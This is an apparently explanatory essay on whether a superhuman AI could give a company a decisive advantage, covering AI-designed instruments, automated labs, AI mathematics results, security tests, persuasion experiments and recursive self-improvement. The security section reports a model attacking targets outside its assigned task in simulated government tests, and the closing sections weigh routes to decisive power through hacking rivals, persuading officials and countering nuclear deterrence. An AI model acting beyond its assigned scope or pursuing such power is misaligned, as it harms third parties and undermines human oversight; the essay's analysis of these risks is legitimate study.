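All these results come from simulations. The main comparison covers noise from the light and the lasers, and the team analysed noise from heat separately. If the designs work, the largest benefit may be that less has to be built. Krenn and colleagues say that most of the designs would not need extreme changes to the existing LIGO sites or new vacuum tubes kilometres long. Good design can thus let an upgrade answer a question that seemed to need a new observatory, which saves far more time than designing the same observatory faster. Engineers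 would still have to make and install the mirrors and find the faults.

Particle physicists are trying similar methods. Hill and Ryoo (2026), in *GRACE*, describe an AI agent that reads a paper about an experiment, builds a simplified simulation of it and proposes changes to the detector's shape and materials. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) argues that the best opportunities are in facilities that nobody has started building, where no existing hardware restricts the design. It also suggests using AI to improve mature plans, such as the second phase of DUNE, an American neutrino experiment, where engineers could adjust the beam, target and detector together.

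The most practical evidence comes from small instruments. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), by physicists at the University of Maryland, describes six projects with AI agents. One agent turned a published idea for a microwave device into a ready-to-make design. Another found a sequence of control pulses that worked more than ten times better in simulation, and a third helped get a real nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer running, with a precision of about one cycle per second. These results show that agents can do such work, but not how often they succeed, because the physicists judged their own projects and reported only six.

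These results fit the suggestion in *Nature*'s review of Krauss's 2026 book that AI is most useful as a designer of tools. That is probably right for instruments that a laboratory can make in weeks, because design is a large share of the work. For a machine like the Large Hadron Collider, design is a small share of the work, unless the new design is much easier to build.

### Automated laboratories

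In a self-driving laboratory, a computer chooses experiments, has machines carry them out and uses the results to choose the next ones. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any system that closes at least one such loop, even if it only recommends the next step to a person. Many of these systems would be ordinary optimisation programs.

In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool had a wheeled robot mix and test catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The chemists had chosen the ingredients and the goal. Language models have since taken over more of the planning. *Anubuddhi* (2025) describes Coscientist, a 2023 system built on GPT-4 that read equipment manuals, controlled laboratory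 instruments and improved reaction conditions. It is unrelated to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist.

Robots help most when researchers can run many small experiments in parallel. They help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and they cannot make a crystal grow faster than its chemistry allows. Bisht and colleagues note that calculating a material's stability takes hours, while trying to make it can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. Critics of the A-Lab in Berkeley objected to how its results were interpreted.

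Current AI systems are also weaker at interpreting results than at producing them. According to cpwalker's essay, experts who checked reports by Kosmos, an AI research system released in 2025, found that 85% of its statements about data analysis were accurate, but only 57.9% of its interpretations were. A superhuman thinker would presumably not have this weakness. For now, though, poor thinking causes some delays in automated laboratories that faster robots would not remove.

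## Fields where an advantage needs no new instrument

A superhuman thinker could pull ahead of its rivals without a new instrument in fields where people already know the relevant laws or rules, feedback comes from computation or existing channels such as the internet, and results are easy to check. Work in these fields doesn't have to wait for physical processes such as crystal growth, which no robot can speed up beyond what the chemistry allows.

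The third criterion is easy to underrate. If it costs g to think of a possible answer and c to check it, and a share q of the answers turn out to be right, the average cost of a right answer is

cost = (g + c) / q

Suppose a superhuman thinker gets g down to almost nothing and one in a hundred of its answers is right. If checking an answer takes one second on a computer, finding a right one takes 100 seconds on average. If each check is a three-month experiment and the experiments run one after another, it takes 25 years.

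The table applies the criteria to the four fields that come closest to meeting them.

| Field | Are the rules known? | Source of feedback | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Computation | Low if a computer can check the proof |
| Software and computer security | Yes | Running the program | Low on one's own copy, higher on somebody else's system |
| Persuasion | Only roughly | Conversations | Low for a change of mind today, high for a lasting one |
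| AI research | Partly | Training and testing models | Low for small changes, high for large training runs |

### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI corrected the test because it found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even experts who write problems with known answers make many mistakes.

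On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, Quanta Magazine reported. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The agents found one that does. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the solution took 88 hours, and writing it out formally and verifying it took 17 more.

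The verification used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for Navier-Stokes does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

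On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and it published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

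Most of these results still lack an independent check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, over 200 still depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

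Human checking is slow partly because the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. This is bad for mathematics as a shared human activity, but it matters less for a strategic advantage, because a company can use a correct theorem that no human understands if a computer has checked it.

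However, few theorems give anyone power. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that a version of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. Most physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements, so the proof would change little in their work.

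A result about computing could matter more. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles in which somebody has to find values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. It holds that in the worst case any method needs at least

2^(c × n) steps

for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI says its model has disproved this, and it published the argument so that experts could examine it. If the disproof is right, a faster method exists, but it may not be a useful one. Take an invented case with 400 variables, where an old method needs 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. A new method that needs 2^√400, or 2²⁰, steps would take a thousandth of a second. But proofs of this kind often ignore constant factors, and if each step of the new method hid a billion smaller ones, it would take 12 days. Nor would such a method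 solve the sign problem that blocks calculations of neutron stars, which needs a much larger speed-up.

### Software and computer security

Programs follow rules that people wrote, and a programmer can find out whether a change works by running the program. TechSpot points out that clear pass-or-fail tests also let AI companies train their models by repeated trial and error, which is harder in fields where nobody can be sure what is correct. This probably explains much of why AI systems improved so quickly at programming and mathematics.

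The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has found the same rapid improvement in computer security. In 2026 the difficulty of the security tasks that AI systems could complete grew faster than the earlier trend had suggested. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. In September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's security filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model.

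These tests show that attacking software needs no new instrument, but they are weaker evidence of how well an attacker would do against a careful opponent. The company network in the April test had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. A real attacker also lacks a copy of the target's system. It may not know which programs the target runs or how they are set up, and thinking longer won't tell it if what it does know fits many possibilities equally well. It could find out by trying things on the real system, but each attempt might alert the defenders.

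Cryptography, the set of methods that keep messages secret, also depends on mathematics. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 running Claude to look for weaknesses in these methods and found some. Such weaknesses often don't provide a practical way to read anyone's messages, but finding these took only computing.

### Persuasion

Nobody knows the laws of persuasion the way physicists know the law of gravity, but a persuader can find out within minutes whether an attempt worked, and needs only a way to send messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100,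 chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The table gives the average shift compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI systems shifted opinion.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
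| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the proposals, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. These 43 improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

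In a fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. It sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiments show that machines can persuade better than people by writing more. They give little reason to think that the AI found better arguments, and they don't show whether a superhuman thinker could.

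Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Donations no longer differed. A persuader who wants lasting results might therefore need to keep talking to people, and would need months to find out whether that worked. The participants had also agreed to be in a study, unlike most voters and officials.

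### AI research

AI researchers run their experiments on computers they already own, and Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI now does much of this work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of the companies' own measures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
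- Its technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- In comparisons of research decisions, Claude made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These numbers are hard to interpret because more code does not necessarily mean more progress, people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the companies benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, which might be expected if its staff were four times as productive and nothing else held them up.

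Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. That happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

They put the first number at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, based on the finding that multiplying computing power by 2.7 raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities by about 6.5 points. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

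Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. If staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point was worth

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9%. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to roughly 0.6 of another point, which leads to a further third of a point, and the gains fade after about two and a half points in all. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

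The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff time is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could be soon.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about the speed, but it considers a later stage, when AI systems can do all the research themselves. It finds that better software alone could then produce dramatically more capable AI within months. It argues that limited computing power for experiments and the months it can take to train a new model would both slow progress without necessarily stopping it.

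*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates how much each generation of AI improves the next from how long each generation takes. Even with each generation improving the next by more than it had gained itself, progress would speed up slowly if every generation took a year to train and deploy.

The loop might also speed up only some kinds of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to start with tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Amdahl's law applies here too, so making half of the computing for a training run almost free would only halve the run's cost. A system that got much better at software might be no better at running a company or designing a drug.

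### Known principles that were not enough

A field does not belong on this list just because its principles are known. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in their uranium bomb. The pieces would come together slowly enough that a stray neutron could start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. Plutonium nuclei occasionally split by themselves and release neutrons. In the first tiny samples, made with cyclotrons, this happened rarely enough for the plan to work.

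That spring Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor in Tennessee and found that it split by itself far more often. Reactors turn some of the plutonium into a heavier form, plutonium-240, which is much less stable. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned in 1943 that this might happen, but no one could calculate the rate. A nucleus splits by itself when it gets through an energy barrier, and an error of about a sixth in the barrier's height can change the calculated rate roughly a millionfold. In July the laboratory dropped the gun design for plutonium and reorganised to work on a much harder one. Its detectors were good enough to measure the splitting, but it had needed the reactor to make the plutonium to test.

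Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of standard biology lab tasks over eight weeks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core series of tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences may be due to chance.

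The result fits what Collins found with lasers, that written instructions alone are seldom enough, but it is weaker evidence about a superhuman thinker. The models dated from mid-2025, and so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A much better adviser that watched through a camera might also have spotted mistakes the novices could not describe.

### Whether these fields could give a decisive advantage

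The argument that a company could gain an advantage without new instruments begins with AI research. A company that gets ahead there can improve its AI on the computers it already has, which also makes it better at security, persuasion and business. Skill in security could give it access to rivals' secrets or let it disrupt their work. Persuasion could win over officials, investors and voters, and selling software and advice would bring in money. The company would not have to discover new physics or build a factory if it could influence people who already own factories.

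An obvious objection is that rivals have similar tools. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The night before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said they had solved a related problem widely seen as a step towards it, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning of their progress and adopting their method, which OpenAI denies. Either the two groups worked independently and were very close, or good ideas can spread between rivals within days.

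How much a small lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If a company is L months ahead and the capability of AI doubles every T months, the leader's AI is better by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 1.7, which a rival could probably offset with more computers. If a self-sustaining loop cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would be worth a factor of 64. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. So the claim that rivals will keep up is most convincing if the loop stays as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it is now.

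Defenders also adapt. Companies can search their own programs for flaws before an attacker does, and with better information, since they have the code. But they have to find nearly all of them. If a program has 100 serious flaws and its maker fixes 95, an attacker with an even chance of finding each of the other five will find at least one 97% of the time. Fixes also have to reach every machine, and some hospitals and power stations run old software for years. Persuasion may be easier to resist, since its effects fade and the other side can use AI too, though people have limited time to listen to both.

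The objection that power over physical things needs factories and time applies even to AI research, because computers are physical. Making more of them takes lithography machines that only one company sells, as well as electricity, land and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A government that feared a company's lead could cut off the company's electricity, unless the company had already persuaded it not to.

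The objection is strongest when the opponent has nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive advantage over such a country, a rival would have to be confident it could prevent retaliation. Some of the weapons are on submarines that hide in the ocean for months and rarely send messages, so breaking into computers on land might not stop them. Finding a quiet submarine means picking out a weak signal from a noisy sea, and a superhuman thinker might get more out of existing recordings than navies do. If the signal is too faint for today's sensors, the thinker would need better sensors, and ships or satellites to carry them.
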